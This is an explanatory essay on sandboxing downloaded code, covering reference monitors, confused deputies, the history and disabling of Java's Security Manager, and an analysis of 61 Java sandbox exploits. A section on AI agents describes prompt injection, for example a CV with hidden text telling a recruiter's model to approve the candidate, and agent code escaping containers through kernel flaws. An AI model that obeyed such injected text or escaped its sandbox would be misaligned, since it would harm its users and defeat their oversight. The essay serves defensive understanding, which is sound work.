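# Lessons from sandboxing untrusted mobile code in Java, browsers and WebAssembly

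## What a sandbox for downloaded code has to specify

A sandbox is an environment that limits what the code inside it can read, change or contact. Web browsers have needed sandboxes since 1995, when they began to run Java applets and JavaScript, small programs that arrive with a web page and start without anyone installing them. Java's Security Manager, the browser's same-origin policy, restricted subsets of JavaScript, Content Security Policy, Native Client and WebAssembly all try to specify and enforce what an untrusted program may do on a user's computer. AI agents (language models that pursue a task by calling tools) have recently raised the same problem in another form, because they write programs and run them on their users' machines.

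### Code that nobody installed

Security engineers call a program mobile code if it arrives from elsewhere and runs on the receiver's machine without prior review. The glossary of NIST, the US standards institute, emphasizes that such software runs "without explicit installation or execution by the recipient". Opening a newspaper's home page runs mobile code, and scripts from the newspaper, its advertisers and its audience-measurement firms may all be running before the reader finishes the first headline.

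*Guidelines on Active Content and Mobile Code* (Jansen, Winograd and Scarfone, 2008) sorts the technical defences into filters, signatures, proofs and cages. A filter inspects incoming code and blocks whatever looks harmful, but no program can decide with certainty whether an arbitrary program is harmful. A signature identifies who signed the code but doesn't show how the code behaves, and even the identity can be false. In 2001, someone posing as an employee of a well-known software maker obtained a publisher's certificate. A proof comes with the code, and the receiver's machine checks it before running anything, but it covers only the properties the receiver thought to require. A cage lets the code run and blocks forbidden actions as the code attempts them.

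A sandbox confines downloaded code so that the receiver can run it without having to judge the author or the author's intentions. For this to work, somebody has to write down what the code may do.

### Policy and enforcement

The code in the sandbox is the guest, and the program or machine that runs it is the host. On a web page, the script is the guest and the browser is the host. The policy defines what the guest may do, and the enforcement mechanism is the verifier, compiler, runtime check or process boundary that makes the policy hold. The textbook chapter *Access Control Fundamentals* makes the same distinction between a specification of access and the monitor that enforces it. Even a flawless mechanism can't protect the host from harmful actions that the policy allows.

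*Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) gave the classic account of what enforcement requires. The US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer, but existing defences worked by keeping outsiders away from the machine. Anderson's panel assumed a malicious user who had a legitimate account and could write and run any program. A web page's author is in much the same position today.

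The panel proposed a checkpoint called the reference monitor. Whenever a program tries to reach data, a device or another program, the monitor checks the attempt against a list of authorised accesses. The list forms a matrix with a row for each subject (a user or program) and a column for each object (such as a file or device). Each cell holds the operations that the subject may perform on the object. If *M*(*s*, *o*) is the cell in row *s* and column *o*, the monitor should let *s* perform operation *a* on *o* exactly when *a* is in *M*(*s*, *o*).

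Anderson made three demands on any mechanism that implements this idea:

1. The system must always invoke it. If some programs can bypass the check, those programs become part of the security mechanism and have to meet the other two demands themselves.
2. It must be tamper-proof. A guest that can alter the checker has no need to defeat it.
3. It must be small enough for people to analyse and test completely. Otherwise nobody can know whether it meets the first two demands.

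A commercial system of the day, the HIS 635 computer with its GCOS III operating system, failed all three. The hardware kept each user's program inside its own area of memory. But the program had to call the operating system's supervisor for input and output, and most of the supervisor ran with the memory check switched off, so the check was not always in force. Counting the supervisor itself as the checker would not have helped, because it and its supporting software ran to 200,000–300,000 instructions, far too many to analyse completely, and several teams had already broken in.

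A protection mechanism needs to be small because finding its holes requires reading the code line by line. Saltzer and Schroeder explained in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975) that ordinary testing is not enough, since normal use seldom exercises an improper path and a hole therefore causes no symptoms. The mechanism must also prevent every unauthorised use, including those that nobody has yet imagined. Anderson made a similar point about hired attackers, who may find a flaw by breaking in but leave the system's security unknown if they fail.

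None of the three demands concerns the contents of the matrix. An outside authority fills in the cells, and the monitor enforces the resulting policy even if it is foolish. Saltzer and Schroeder advised denying access by default and using an allowlist, a list of what the guest may do. Users complain when a missing allowlist entry breaks a legitimate program, but nobody notices the hole left by an entry missing from a list of prohibitions.

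They also warned that a changeable policy is much harder to judge than a fixed one. To learn whether a user named O'Hara could ever read file X, one has to check O'Hara's current permission, whether O'Hara can change the permissions on X, whether O'Hara can change who may change them, and so on.

### What the host has to trust

The trusted computing base is all the code and hardware that must work correctly for the policy to hold. The equivalent for a safe-deposit box includes the lock, which is all that customers tend to think about, as well as the vault door, the clerk who checks signatures and the locksmith who may have kept a copy of the key.

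The same oversight is common with software containers, which package a program with its files and give it a restricted view of the machine. Containers share the host's kernel, the core of the operating system. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026) therefore treats an ordinary container as too weak for code generated by an AI agent, because one kernel flaw is enough for the code to escape. gVisor runs a second kernel as an ordinary program between the container and the host's kernel, while Kata Containers gives each group of containers a small virtual machine with its own kernel. Both reduce direct contact with the host's kernel, but they still have a trusted computing base.

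A sandbox's design should list what it trusts. In *Sandlock*, Wang and Zheng (2026) present a sandbox for agents' code. The sandbox itself has about 7,000 lines, few enough for a careful reader to get through. They state that it relies on the Linux kernel and the software that runs the agent, and that kernel flaws are out of scope.

A language model is poorly suited to being part of the trusted computing base. Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025), in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*, note that training a model never to do something only makes it less likely to do it. If a monitor refuses 99% of forbidden requests, an attacker can search for the 1% it allows.

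### Least privilege and the confused deputy

Least privilege is the principle that code gets only the permissions its task needs. Jansen and colleagues applied it to mobile code, using Java's Security Manager, which Java has since disabled, as their example of fine-grained permissions. They also explained that developers neglect the principle because a program is easier to write with every permission enabled, and it is easy to forget to remove the unneeded ones before release.

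Even carefully granted permissions can go wrong when a program with more authority acts for someone with less. Suppose a caller asks a caretaker to leave a parcel "in my flat, number 12", but number 12 belongs to someone else. The caretaker's master key opens the door as it should, and the caretaker leaves a stranger's parcel in the flat. Security engineers call a program that is misled in this way a confused deputy.

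*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) gave the problem its name and describes an incident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare's compiler, the program that translates source code into machine code, kept usage statistics in a system directory, so the engineers gave it permission to write there. Customers could also name a file to receive debugging output. One customer named the billing file, which was in the same directory. The compiler's permission covered that directory, so the operating system allowed the write, and the company lost its billing information.

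Hardy's account is useful mainly for its description of the repairs that failed. Making the compiler refuse every file in the system directory would have blocked users who had legitimate reasons to use those files, and refusing only the billing file by name would have left other sensitive files unprotected. The engineers then added a system call that let the compiler choose between its own authority and the customer's, but some applications soon needed more than two authorities. By Hardy's last count, the rule for opening a file contained fourteen "and"s and "or"s. Each new clause either allowed something and opened holes in previously secure programs, or restricted something and broke legitimate ones.

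Hardy's solution was the capability, an unforgeable token that identifies an object and grants the right to use it. A customer would give the compiler a token for the output file instead of its name, and a customer with no right to the billing file would have no token for it. Rajani, Garg and Rezk later proved in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks* that access control and capabilities differ fundamentally. They also gave the first formal definition of freedom from confused deputy attacks for programs in a given language.

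### Escape and permitted harm

An escape occurs when the guest does something that the policy forbids, which in the notation above means performing *a* on *o* when *a* is not in *M*(*s*, *o*). Permitted harm is damage done by actions that the policy allows. Jansen and colleagues describe a hijacked script on a web server whose low privileges are still enough to mail out the system's password file. The script's row of the matrix allows both reading the file and sending mail, and the matrix has no cell for the combination of the two, which causes the damage.

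The missing requirement is confinement, which Saltzer and Schroeder defined as letting a borrowed program use data while ensuring that it cannot release them. Confinement restricts where information flows, and a list of separate permissions does not express that restriction. Patching does not help, because every check worked correctly. Someone has to change the policy, which usually prevents the guest from doing something it was meant to do.

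### Four places where confinement fails

Failures of confinement begin in one of four places, though an attack can use several in a row.

1. The policy grants too much. The result is permitted harm. The author of the policy may have been careless, but a tight policy can also be hard to write. Christodorescu and colleagues take the request "comment on GitLab issue 745 that we're done", given to an agent that operates a web browser. Least privilege would allow it to open that one page and write in that one comment box, with nothing else in the user's session. When the user next asks for a summary of the issue, the right policy is a different one. The policy's vocabulary can also be too coarse. Wang and Zheng observe that a rule which allows connections to a given network address also allows an attacker's service at the same address.

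2. Trusted code behind the host interface acts for the guest. The host interface is the set of functions through which the guest can ask the host to act, for instance to open a file or draw on the screen. A guest without one could compute but could not deliver a result. The functions run with the host's authority, so each of them is a potential confused deputy. Tymshare's compiler failed here: the customer had no right to overwrite the billing file, yet every check that the operating system made came out as its rules required.

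3. The verifier, compiler or runtime enforces the policy wrongly. Here the policy is sound and the mechanism has a bug. Wang and Zheng guard against a typical one. A supervisor reads the network address that a guest wants to contact and approves it. The kernel then reads the address again from the guest's memory in order to make the connection, and in the moment between the two readings another part of the guest swaps in a forbidden address. Their remedy is to copy the address once, check the copy and have the supervisor connect from that copy.

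4. Hardware or surroundings break an assumption. Anderson's monitor presupposed working hardware, physical security, protected communication lines and correct identification of users. Saltzer and Schroeder's list of precautions included shielding the computer, so that nobody could reconstruct data from its electromagnetic radiation. Signals of this kind are side channels: they leak information through a physical effect of the computation, much as a neighbour learns about a quarrel through the wall. Wang and Zheng exclude them from what their sandbox promises to stop.

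### Scripts written by AI agents

A script written by an AI agent puts the host in much the same position as mobile code does, even if it doesn't come from a remote server. It is new at each run, so there is no fixed program to analyse and, as Christodorescu and colleagues point out, no developer who could declare what it needs. People seldom review it before it runs, and according to Wang and Zheng, a single task can launch commands and generated snippets dozens of times a minute. Strangers may also have influenced the script, because a language model receives instructions and data as one stream of text, and a sentence in a web page or file can redirect it. This attack is known as prompt injection. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025), written by David C for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, describes a CV with hidden text that tells a recruiter's model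 to approve the candidate. Christodorescu and colleagues compare prompt injection with the way web pages load further scripts, except that a browser has the address each script came from, while the source of an instruction in a model's input is hard to establish. An applet came from a stranger and had no claim on the user's files, whereas an agent's script usually works for the user, on a machine that holds the user's source code and login keys, and may need some of them to do its job. The agent is therefore both an untrusted guest and the user's deputy. David C calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies, whose designers can reduce the risk but not remove it, and passes on a rule from an exchange between the programmers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that a model processing text from some party should have no more privileges than that party has.

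## Java's permission policy, from applets to the disabling of the Security Manager

Java's first permission policy could be short because applets had no legitimate need to access the user's disk. The Applet class shipped with version 1.0 of the Java Development Kit (JDK) in 1996, and browsers ran applets in a virtual machine, the program that executes Java's compiled code. Race (2025) recalls in *So Long and Thanks for All the Applets* that an applet could not reach anything on the user's computer without permission, could open network connections only to the server it came from, and had to ask the user before printing. A component called the Security Manager enforced these rules. Its policy language later grew so complicated that few developers used it, and Java's maintainers disabled the Security Manager in 2025.

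### From two kinds of code to many

*JEP 411* (Mullan, 2021), a formal proposal to change the JDK, tells the history from the maintainers' side. Java 1.0 had only eight standard packages whose names began with "java.", so its programmers could put a call to the Security Manager before every sensitive operation. The policy let classes on the local machine do everything, but denied applets from a remote machine access to files and other local resources.

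The maintainers then introduced signed applets, remote code that the Security Manager could treat as trusted and give the same access as a local program. Java 1.1 also expanded the libraries, adding database connections, calls to objects on other machines, and reflection, which lets a program inspect and manipulate classes while it runs. Because the policy only distinguished trusted code from untrusted code, all trusted code gained all these abilities, whether it needed them or not.

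Java 1.2 replaced the split between local and remote code with least privilege. It treated all code as untrusted by default, and users granted specific permissions to code from specific places. A program installed on the user's disk could have fewer rights than an applet from the internet. Besides stopping malicious code from strangers, the Security Manager was now also supposed to limit the damage when an attacker exploited a bug in a benign local program.

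A policy file for an imaginary program that prepares sales reports might look like this:

```
grant codeBase "file:/opt/shop/reports.jar" {
    permission java.io.FilePermission "/srv/sales/-", "read";
    permission java.net.SocketPermission "localhost:5432", "connect";
    permission java.lang.RuntimePermission "exitVM";
};
```

The first line identifies the code by where Java loaded it from, here a JAR file (an archive of Java classes). A policy can also require that a particular party signed the code. The second line lets the program read every file below one directory, the third lets it connect to a database on the same machine, and the fourth lets it shut down the virtual machine. That last permission has a name but no list of actions. Code either has such a permission or doesn't, according to the documentation from OpenJDK, the open-source project that develops the JDK.

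The Security Manager blocks everything else. If the program tries to write a log file, it gets an error because the policy file has no line allowing it. The administrator can add that line or replace the whole list with a single permission, AllPermission, which OpenJDK provided to make it easier to grant many permissions at once.

### Stack inspection

A policy file sets the permissions for each JAR, but a running Java program mixes code from many sources. When an application calls a library that calls the JDK's file-reading code, that code must check whether to open the file. If the check considered only the JDK's own permissions, any applet could read any file by calling the JDK, which is an example of the confused deputy problem.

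Java's solution was stack inspection. The call stack is the list of methods that have started but not yet finished. Each class belongs to a protection domain, which groups code by its source and permissions. Inoue and Forrest, in *Inferring Java Security Policies through Dynamic Sandboxing*, give the example of opening a file, which is allowed only if every domain on the stack has the permission.

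1. The sensitive method asks the Security Manager for a particular permission, such as reading a given file.
2. The Security Manager looks at the newest frame and finds the protection domain of its class. If that domain lacks the permission, the method raises an exception and the file stays closed.
3. Otherwise the check moves to the caller's frame and repeats the test, down to the oldest frame.
4. It then applies the restrictions that the current thread (a line of execution within the program) inherited from the thread that started it. Without this step, an applet could shed its own frames by starting a new thread.

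In the matrix notation used for Anderson's monitor, the subject is a chain of callers *s*₁, …, *s*ₙ, with *s*₁ the newest. The chain may perform *a* on *o* exactly when *a* is in *M*(*s*₁, *o*) ∩ *M*(*s*₂, *o*) ∩ … ∩ *M*(*s*ₙ, *o*). Adding a caller never enlarges this set, so untrusted code gains no permissions by calling trusted code.

The rule is also too strict to live with, as Mullan and Buckley, in *JEP 486*, show with an example from the JDK. The method LocalDateTime.now() returns the current date and time. To do so, the JDK has to read its time-zone database, which is a file. Suppose that an application with no permission to read files asks for the time. Slightly simplified, the stack looks like this when the check begins:

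| Frame, newest first | Code belongs to | May read the file? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Method that opens the file | JDK | Yes |
| 2. Method that loads the time-zone data | JDK | Yes |
| 3. LocalDateTime.now() | JDK | Yes |
| 4. The application's own method | Application | No |

The check passes three frames and fails at the fourth. An application that can't read files therefore can't find out the time.

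To prevent this, the JDK's programmers wrap the reading of the database in a call to the method doPrivileged. The check still starts at the newest frame, but it stops after the frame that called doPrivileged. If that is frame *k*, the intersection runs only from *s*₁ to *s*ₖ. In the example *k* is 2 and both frames belong to the JDK, so the read succeeds even though the application lacks the permission.

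This use of doPrivileged is safe because the application can't choose the file and receives only the time. If the same block accepted a file name from its caller, any applet could use it to read the user's documents. With stack inspection, Tymshare's engineers could have repaired their compiler reasonably well by wrapping the code that wrote usage statistics in doPrivileged and leaving the customer's debugging output outside it. The customer's lack of permission would then have protected the billing file. But someone has to decide correctly what to wrap for every such operation in every library. Stack inspection also considers only callers that are still running, so it misses untrusted code that supplies a file name and returns before trusted code opens the file.

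### What the permissions cost

By the time Mullan and Buckley proposed disabling the Security Manager, over 1,000 methods in Java's libraries had to check for permission, and over 1,200 had to raise their own privileges as the time-zone code does. The documented checks alone were in 264 classes across 73 packages. A forgotten check let a guest bypass the policy, and a careless use of doPrivileged created a confused deputy. Anderson had wanted a checker small enough for people to analyse completely, but Java's was spread throughout the standard library. The core library team reviewed every change to any of these methods and had to design each new feature with the permissions in mind. The project also had about 4,000 tests for the Security Manager.

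Even when the checks worked correctly, code could do things it should not have been allowed to do. Mullan notes that some permissions allowed a series of individually safe operations whose combined effect should have required a stronger permission. The hijacked web script that Jansen and colleagues describe had exploited the same gap.

Mullan's first complaint is that the Security Manager offered developers no partial security. A developer might want only to restrict which directory a program reads from. Granting permission to read that directory isn't enough, because switching on the Security Manager also blocks writing files and every other sensitive operation that the program performs. The developer must discover and grant all of these permissions. The policy language had no negative grant, so nobody could write "everything except reading files". Denying by default, as Saltzer and Schroeder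 advised, requires this work, and there is a lot of it when a program has hundreds of legitimate needs that nobody has written down.

Libraries lengthened the list of permissions an application needed. If a reporting library writes temporary files, the application that called it is still on the stack, so the application also needs permission to write those files, even if its own code never does. Permissions therefore spread from libraries to their callers, contrary to the principle of least privilege that the design was meant to serve. A library's developer could prevent this with `doPrivileged`, but had to learn secure-coding rules that Mullan considers "far beyond the interest of most developers".

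Mullan also blames the slowness of the access-control algorithm, which is why Java left the Security Manager off by default for programs started from the command line. Another problem Mullan cites is the lack of tools to work out which permissions a program needed. Inoue and Forrest had proposed inferring a minimal policy automatically from a program's behaviour, a method they called dynamic sandboxing. However, a backup routine that runs once a year may not appear in the recorded behaviour, and the resulting policy will then block it.

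Terse Systems' *Self-Protecting Sandbox using SecurityManager* (2015), a practitioner's account, reports that server applications mostly ran with the Security Manager off or with AllPermission, which leaves the code that holds it equally unrestricted. Mullan and Buckley agree that very few applications enabled the Security Manager, and that most of those granted all permissions. They rely on their experience and give no count, and as maintainers they had an interest in ending the work of supporting it. A study from a decade earlier, by researchers who wanted to strengthen the sandbox, supports the same conclusion.

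### How open-source programs used the Security Manager

Coker, Maass and colleagues (2015) suspected that Java gave developers more flexibility than they needed and that the surplus mainly helped attackers. In *Evaluating the Flexibility of the Java Sandbox*, they compared how benign open-source applications and exploits used the Security Manager. They found that developers regularly misunderstood or misused the security mechanisms. The benign applications left much of the flexibility unused, and they used the Security Manager in clearly different ways from the exploits.

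Java allowed a running program to replace the Security Manager or change its policy if the policy gave it permission to do so. In *Further Defenses for the Security Manager*, Maass (2015) called a Security Manager "defenseless" if its policy granted any permission that would let code change the manager or the policy, such as permission to install a new Security Manager, and "self-protecting" if it granted none. Code with even one of these permissions could remove all the policy's other restrictions. A defenseless manager's policy is an example of the changeable policies that Saltzer and Schroeder warned about.

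The team derived two rules, which would apply only when a self-protecting manager was in place:

- A class may not load a more privileged class, or cause Java to load one, unless the more privileged class is in a package on Java's list of restricted packages.
- The application may not change the Security Manager or its policy in any way.

The researchers enforced these rules with a monitoring program attached to the virtual machine. The rules stopped all ten Java 7 exploits tested without breaking the benign applications. That is a strong result for two short rules, and it supports the suspicion that Java allowed much more flexibility than applications needed. However, the sample was small (Philipp Holzinger and colleagues later collected 61 working exploits), and the exploits predated the rules. Attackers often disabled the Security Manager because it was convenient, but an attacker who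 already had privileged code running might have managed without doing so.

Performance was also an obstacle. Maass measured an overhead of 1–2% for the first rule. The second slowed applets drastically because it required turning off the just-in-time compiler, which translates Java code into fast machine code as the program runs. Maass expected the overhead to fall if Oracle, the company that leads Java's development, built the rules into the virtual machine.

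Oracle's Jeff Nisewanger replied that the company was already looking into restrictions on changing the Security Manager. The rule about loading classes looked harder. Nisewanger asked whether code could evade it by calling doPrivileged or by having another thread load the class. Java also loads classes for reasons that have little to do with the current callers, such as finding a parent class or verifying other code, and the virtual machine may load a class early at any time. The stack at that moment therefore can't always show which code caused the class to be loaded. Compatibility with applets was also unresolved, and in January 2015 Maass was still asking Oracle for a collection of them to test on.

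### Switching it off

By then applets were falling out of use. Browser makers were removing support for the plugins that ran them, and Oracle dropped its own plugin from the JDK in 2018. Mullan argued that the threat had changed too. According to *JEP 411*, the Security Manager could not address 19 of the 25 most dangerous types of software weakness on a 2020 industry list. Many attacks now arrive as malicious data that a trusted program mishandles. This is a good reason for the maintainers to spend their time on other work, but it isn't an argument against sandboxing for anyone who still runs untrusted code.

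The withdrawal took several releases.

| Release | What changed |
|---|---|
| Java 17 (2021) | The maintainers marked the Security Manager for removal, and Java began to warn anyone who enabled it |
| Java 18 (2022) | Java refused by default to let a running program install a Security Manager |
| JDK 24 (2025) | Nobody could enable the Security Manager any more |
| JDK 25 (2025) | The maintainers began to mark the permission classes for removal |
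| JDK 26 (March 2026) | The Applet API disappeared, while the Security Manager's API remained |

The Security Manager's API (application programming interface), the set of functions that other programs can call, remains in Java because old libraries still use it. Oracle's *The Security Manager Is Permanently Disabled* describes how Java now behaves. Starting Java with the Security Manager enabled produces an error, and the program exits. A call to doPrivileged just runs the code passed to it. The function that looks up the current Security Manager reports that there is none, so a library that calls it normally skips its own check. Functions that directly check whether an operation is allowed always refuse it. Mullan and Buckley considered having these functions approve every operation, but an application could then have run insecurely without its maintainers noticing.

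Little code remains behind these functions. Mullan and Buckley expected to delete over 50,000 lines, including tests, and the change described in OpenJDK's *Integrated* removed the virtual machine's code for the privileged stack walk. In JDK 25, OpenJDK's *Deprecate security permission classes for removal* explained that the classes were no longer useful. In its migration guide for JDK 26, Oracle (2026) still promises to remove the API "in a future release". Java 27 followed on 15 September 2026, according to HappyCoders' *Java 27 Features (with Examples)*. The removal is not among the nine features that InfoQ (2026) lists for that version, nor among the six that OpenJDK had planned by August for JDK 28, due in March 2027.

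Java also dropped some forms of mobile code. Its system for calling objects on other machines could download the classes it needed from those machines, but only with the Security Manager enabled. Oracle removed this download feature in JDK 24. Mullan and Buckley write that the early vision of objects travelling between Java machines "did not gain any traction".

### Objections and replacements

A few projects did use the Security Manager seriously. Mullan names Elasticsearch, a search engine that shipped with a policy file restricting its own operations, and Tomcat, a web server for Java applications. Even with Tomcat's policy file, developers had to work out the permissions for their own code and its libraries. NetBeans, a programming environment, instead installed a custom Security Manager to stop plugins from calling System.exit, the method that shuts down the whole Java program, and to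 observe what code was doing.

NetBeans persuaded the maintainers to delay the block on installing a Security Manager from Java 17 to Java 18, as Apache NetBeans' *Better JEP 411 News* (2021) reports. Programs could still install one in Java 17 as before, but with a warning. The maintainers did not agree to keep the checks permanently as a way to intercept calls. Mullan objected that developers would have to learn all about permission checking just to do monitoring, a much simpler task. Mullan and Buckley later reported that they had built and evaluated prototypes of several replacements, but had found the uses too varied and the requirements too vague to justify any of them.

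They instead offered an example of a Java agent, a small program that rewrites an application's code as Java loads it and turns each call to System.exit into an error. This works for a plugin that calls the method by mistake, but it wouldn't stop a hostile one, because the example looks only for direct calls to that method and Java has other ways to shut itself down. Mullan and Buckley acknowledge that malicious code could already bypass the Security Manager's interception in "innumerable ways" when no policy backed it up.

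Derby, Ant, SpotBugs and Tomcat simply removed support for the Security Manager, and Jakarta EE, a standard for business applications in Java, stopped requiring it. Leaving the Security Manager was awkward even for software that had no policy to replace, such as Apache Kafka, a system for streaming messages between programs. Kafka's *KIP-1006* explains that Java had tied the object representing a logged-in user to the Security Manager's machinery, and that the replacement did not exist in Java 17, which Kafka 4.0 still had to support. Kafka's developers therefore had to handle both the old mechanism and its replacement.

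For sandboxing, Mullan and Buckley recommend the tools used to confine other programs: containers, virtual machines, and operating-system features such as seccomp on Linux, which limits the requests a process can make to the kernel. These tools can block a program's access to the network or to files, and far more people know how to use them than know how to use the Security Manager. They work from outside Java, so nobody has to maintain a thousand checks inside its libraries.

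Containers draw the boundary around a whole process. The Security Manager could give a plugin fewer permissions than the program that loaded it, even though both ran in the same virtual machine. In *Run-time configurable sandboxes*, posted to OpenJDK's mailing list, Maass (2015) gave the use of a third-party library that isn't fully trusted as a common reason for wanting this. A container applies the same restrictions to the library and its host, so the library can do everything the host is allowed to do. Mullan and Buckley state that they did not aim to replace the Security Manager's ability to separate the two. A developer who needs it can move the library into its own process with fewer permissions, but must then design an interface for the two processes to exchange messages.

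## What 61 working Java exploits relied on

Researchers at Princeton showed in 1996 that Java's sandbox depended on many parts of the browser, the virtual machine and the class library, and that a mistake in any of them could let an applet escape. A study published twenty years later analyzed 61 working exploits and found that many of them bypassed the sandbox by routing a call through trusted code in the class library.

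### The first applet sandbox

*Java Security* (Dean, Felten and Wallach, 1996) examined two browsers that ran applets, Netscape Navigator 2.0 and Sun Microsystems' HotJava. One flaw undermined the rule that an applet could connect only to the server it came from. The browser looked up the network addresses of that server and of the machine the applet wanted to reach, and allowed the connection if the two lists shared an address. But a domain's owner controls which addresses are listed under its name, so an attacker could list both the applet's own server and a machine inside the victim's company under one name. The applet could then connect to the company's machine. A firewall was little help, because the applet was already running behind it. The researchers demonstrated the flaw with an applet that used the connection to exploit an old bug in a mail program and run commands of their choice.

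Sun and Netscape patched this hole, but another flaw reopened it. The new attack used the class loader, which finds classes and loads them into the virtual machine. Applets were not supposed to create class loaders. If one tried, the class loader's setup code raised an error, and the rules of the Java language prevented the applet from ignoring it. But browsers receive Java programs as compiled bytecode, and the bytecode verifier did not enforce this rule. An applet could therefore create its own class loader and make one class name refer to two different classes. Code written for one class would then handle an object of the other, an error known as type confusion. This let the applet change any field that was private in one class but public in the other, including the Security Manager's private variables.

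David Hopwood found a flaw in how Java handled the names of packages, which are groups of classes. A package name that began with a slash made Java load code from an arbitrary place on the local disk, and Java trusted any code loaded from that disk. The attacker still had to get a file onto the disk, which an applet could do by downloading data that Netscape then cached.

Sun intended the Security Manager to be a reference monitor, but Dean and colleagues found it weak on all three of Anderson's requirements for one. Library programmers could forget to call it, the class-loader attack let an applet tamper with it, and nobody could verify it because Java had no formal definition of what its programs meant. Sun had also not identified a trusted computing base. Dean and colleagues thought that analyzing which components required trust would have revealed the problems they exploited. They predicted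 that people would keep finding flaws, but suspected that competing systems would have looked no better under the same scrutiny.

Java accounted for 87% of web exploits in 2013 and 91% in 2014, according to Cisco figures cited by Holzinger, Hermann and colleagues in *Hardening Java's Access Control by Abolishing Implicit Privilege Elevation*.

### Taking the exploits apart

Holzinger, Triller and colleagues (2016), in *An In-Depth Study of More Than Ten Years of Java Exploitation*, gathered the 87 public Java exploits they could find and ran each one in isolation. For those meant to break the sandbox, they turned on the default Security Manager first and checked afterwards whether it was gone. They discarded the exploits that did not work, cut the rest down to their essential lines and merged those that did the same thing in the same way, which left 61. Of these, 56 bypassed the sandbox completely,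 three disclosed information and two only made the system unusable.

The researchers then divided each exploit into steps, which they called primitives. A primitive describes what a step achieves, not how. For example, different exploits achieved the primitive "load arbitrary classes" through bugs in unrelated parts of the library. Of the 37 primitives, 27 depended on a vulnerability, while the other ten used ordinary Java features to make a vulnerability more useful. The 61 exploits used only 33 different combinations of primitives. When Oracle fixed one bug, an attacker who knew of another with the same effect could substitute it without changing the rest of the exploit. Deciding where one step ends and the next begins takes judgement, so three analysts reviewed the whole classification and settled disagreements by discussion.

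Many of the combinations gave applets access to restricted packages, which are internal packages in Java's library whose classes an application may not load without explicit permission. Some of these classes can define a new class that has every permission. Java mainly checked for permission when code tried to load a restricted class, so code that had obtained one could usually use it without another check.

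The study grouped the primitives into nine weaknesses. One exploit can use several of them, so the shares add up to more than 100%.

| Weakness | What the exploit did | Exploits (of 61) |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised use of restricted classes | Used internal library classes closed to applications | 32 (52%) |
| Loading of arbitrary classes | Obtained classes that it had no right to load | 31 (51%) |
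| Unauthorised definition of privileged classes | Added a class of the attacker's own with all permissions | 31 (51%) |
| Reflective access to methods and fields | Reached private parts of library classes through reflection | 28 (46%) |
| Confused deputies | Called a method by way of trusted library code | 22 (36%) |
| Caller sensitivity | Used methods that examine only their immediate caller | 22 (36%) |
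| Method handles | Used a newer alternative to reflection for the same purposes | 21 (34%) |
| Serialization and type confusion | Rebuilt stored objects in forbidden states, or passed off an object as another type | 9 (15%) |
| Privileged code execution | Ran code in a way that passed any permission check | 7 (11%) |

In 31 exploits, the attacker used a restricted class, typically by loading it, gaining access to its methods and then calling them. Another 28 needed only a single vulnerability, such as one that let the attacker define a fully privileged class directly. The remaining two gained unauthorized access to private fields. One of these cleared the field that stores the current Security Manager, and Java skips every check when no Security Manager is in place.

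These shares describe published exploits, which are not a random sample of Java's flaws. One security research firm, Security Explorations, supplied 52 of the 87. In a three-month project, it had reported 31 issues to Oracle, 17 to IBM and two to Apple. A small team that finds a productive kind of bug will naturally look for more like it, which probably raised the share of some weaknesses in the table. The exploits' CVE identifiers, the numbers a public register assigns to known vulnerabilities, run from 2003 to 2013, so the table doesn't cover flaws in later versions.

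Other methods find flaws that a collection of exploits may miss. *A Security Policy Oracle* compared three implementations of Java's library, looking for functions that made a security check in one but not in another, and found 20 new, confirmed vulnerabilities.

### How a harmless library method becomes a deputy

Stack inspection is supposed to examine every caller before a sensitive operation. Some library methods checked only their immediate caller and skipped the inspection if that caller belonged to Java's own library. *JEP 176* (Rose, Thalinger and Chung, 2013) calls a method caller-sensitive if its behaviour varies with the class of its immediate caller. Many caller-sensitive methods have nothing to do with permission checks, but the ones that skip a check are easy to misuse.

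Holzinger, Hermann and colleagues explain the danger with an imaginary library method that opens any file without a full stack inspection, provided that its immediate caller is library code. At first this does no harm, because the only library code that calls it reads one fixed settings file. In a later release, another programmer adds a convenience method that accepts a file name, puts a slash in front of it and passes it on. When an applet calls the convenience method, a full inspection would find the applet on the stack and refuse, but the file-opening method checks only its immediate caller. That caller is the convenience method, which belongs to the library, so the applet can open any file on the machine.

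The convenience method is a confused deputy, like Tymshare's compiler. Tymshare's engineers gave their compiler its authority deliberately, but the programmer who wrote this one-line wrapper may not know that it has any special authority, because the documentation of such methods seldom mentioned the shortcut.

Shortcuts also break the most useful property of stack inspection, that adding a caller never adds a permission. With a shortcut, Java refuses the call if the applet calls the file-opening method directly, but allows it if the applet goes through a library method.

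The method attackers used most was Class.forName, which finds a class by its name using the class loader of its immediate caller. An applet's class loader blocks access to restricted classes, but when library code makes the call, Java uses a loader that can access every class. In 20 of the 61 exploits, the attacker got library code to call Class.forName or a similar method.

Some deputies were general-purpose code that called whichever method it was given. Ten exploits abused deputies that could call any static method, which is a method that belongs to a class rather than to a particular object. In nine of these cases, the library's programmers had tried to limit calls to their own object's methods by passing that object as the target. This had no effect on static methods, because Java ignores the target when calling them.

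Even identifying the immediate caller was difficult. If a program uses reflection to call a method, the methods that implement reflection also appear on the stack, and Java has to ignore them. Four exploits relied on a case in which Java mistook one of its own intermediate methods for the caller. According to Rose and colleagues, the JDK recognised caller-sensitive methods with the help of a list updated by hand, which they considered "brittle and difficult to maintain". Java 8 replaced the list with a label attached to each such method. An older check assumed that the relevant caller was always fourth on the stack, and the source code included a comment warning programmers not to reorganise the code around it.

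### Implicit and explicit privilege

A shortcut and a call to doPrivileged have similar effects, since both make Java disregard callers further down the stack. But a reviewer can search the source code for doPrivileged. A shortcut raises the privileges of every library method that calls it, and nothing in those methods' code shows this. Oracle's *Secure Coding Guidelines for Java SE* (2025) describe the effect as an "implicit" doPrivileged action and advise developers to avoid making methods caller-sensitive.

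More than 20 of the exploits that Holzinger and colleagues studied abused implicit elevation. Only four abused library code that had explicitly raised its privileges, and all four relied on flaws specific to IBM's version of Java. The researchers took this as a sign that explicit elevation is easier to control, but called for further studies.

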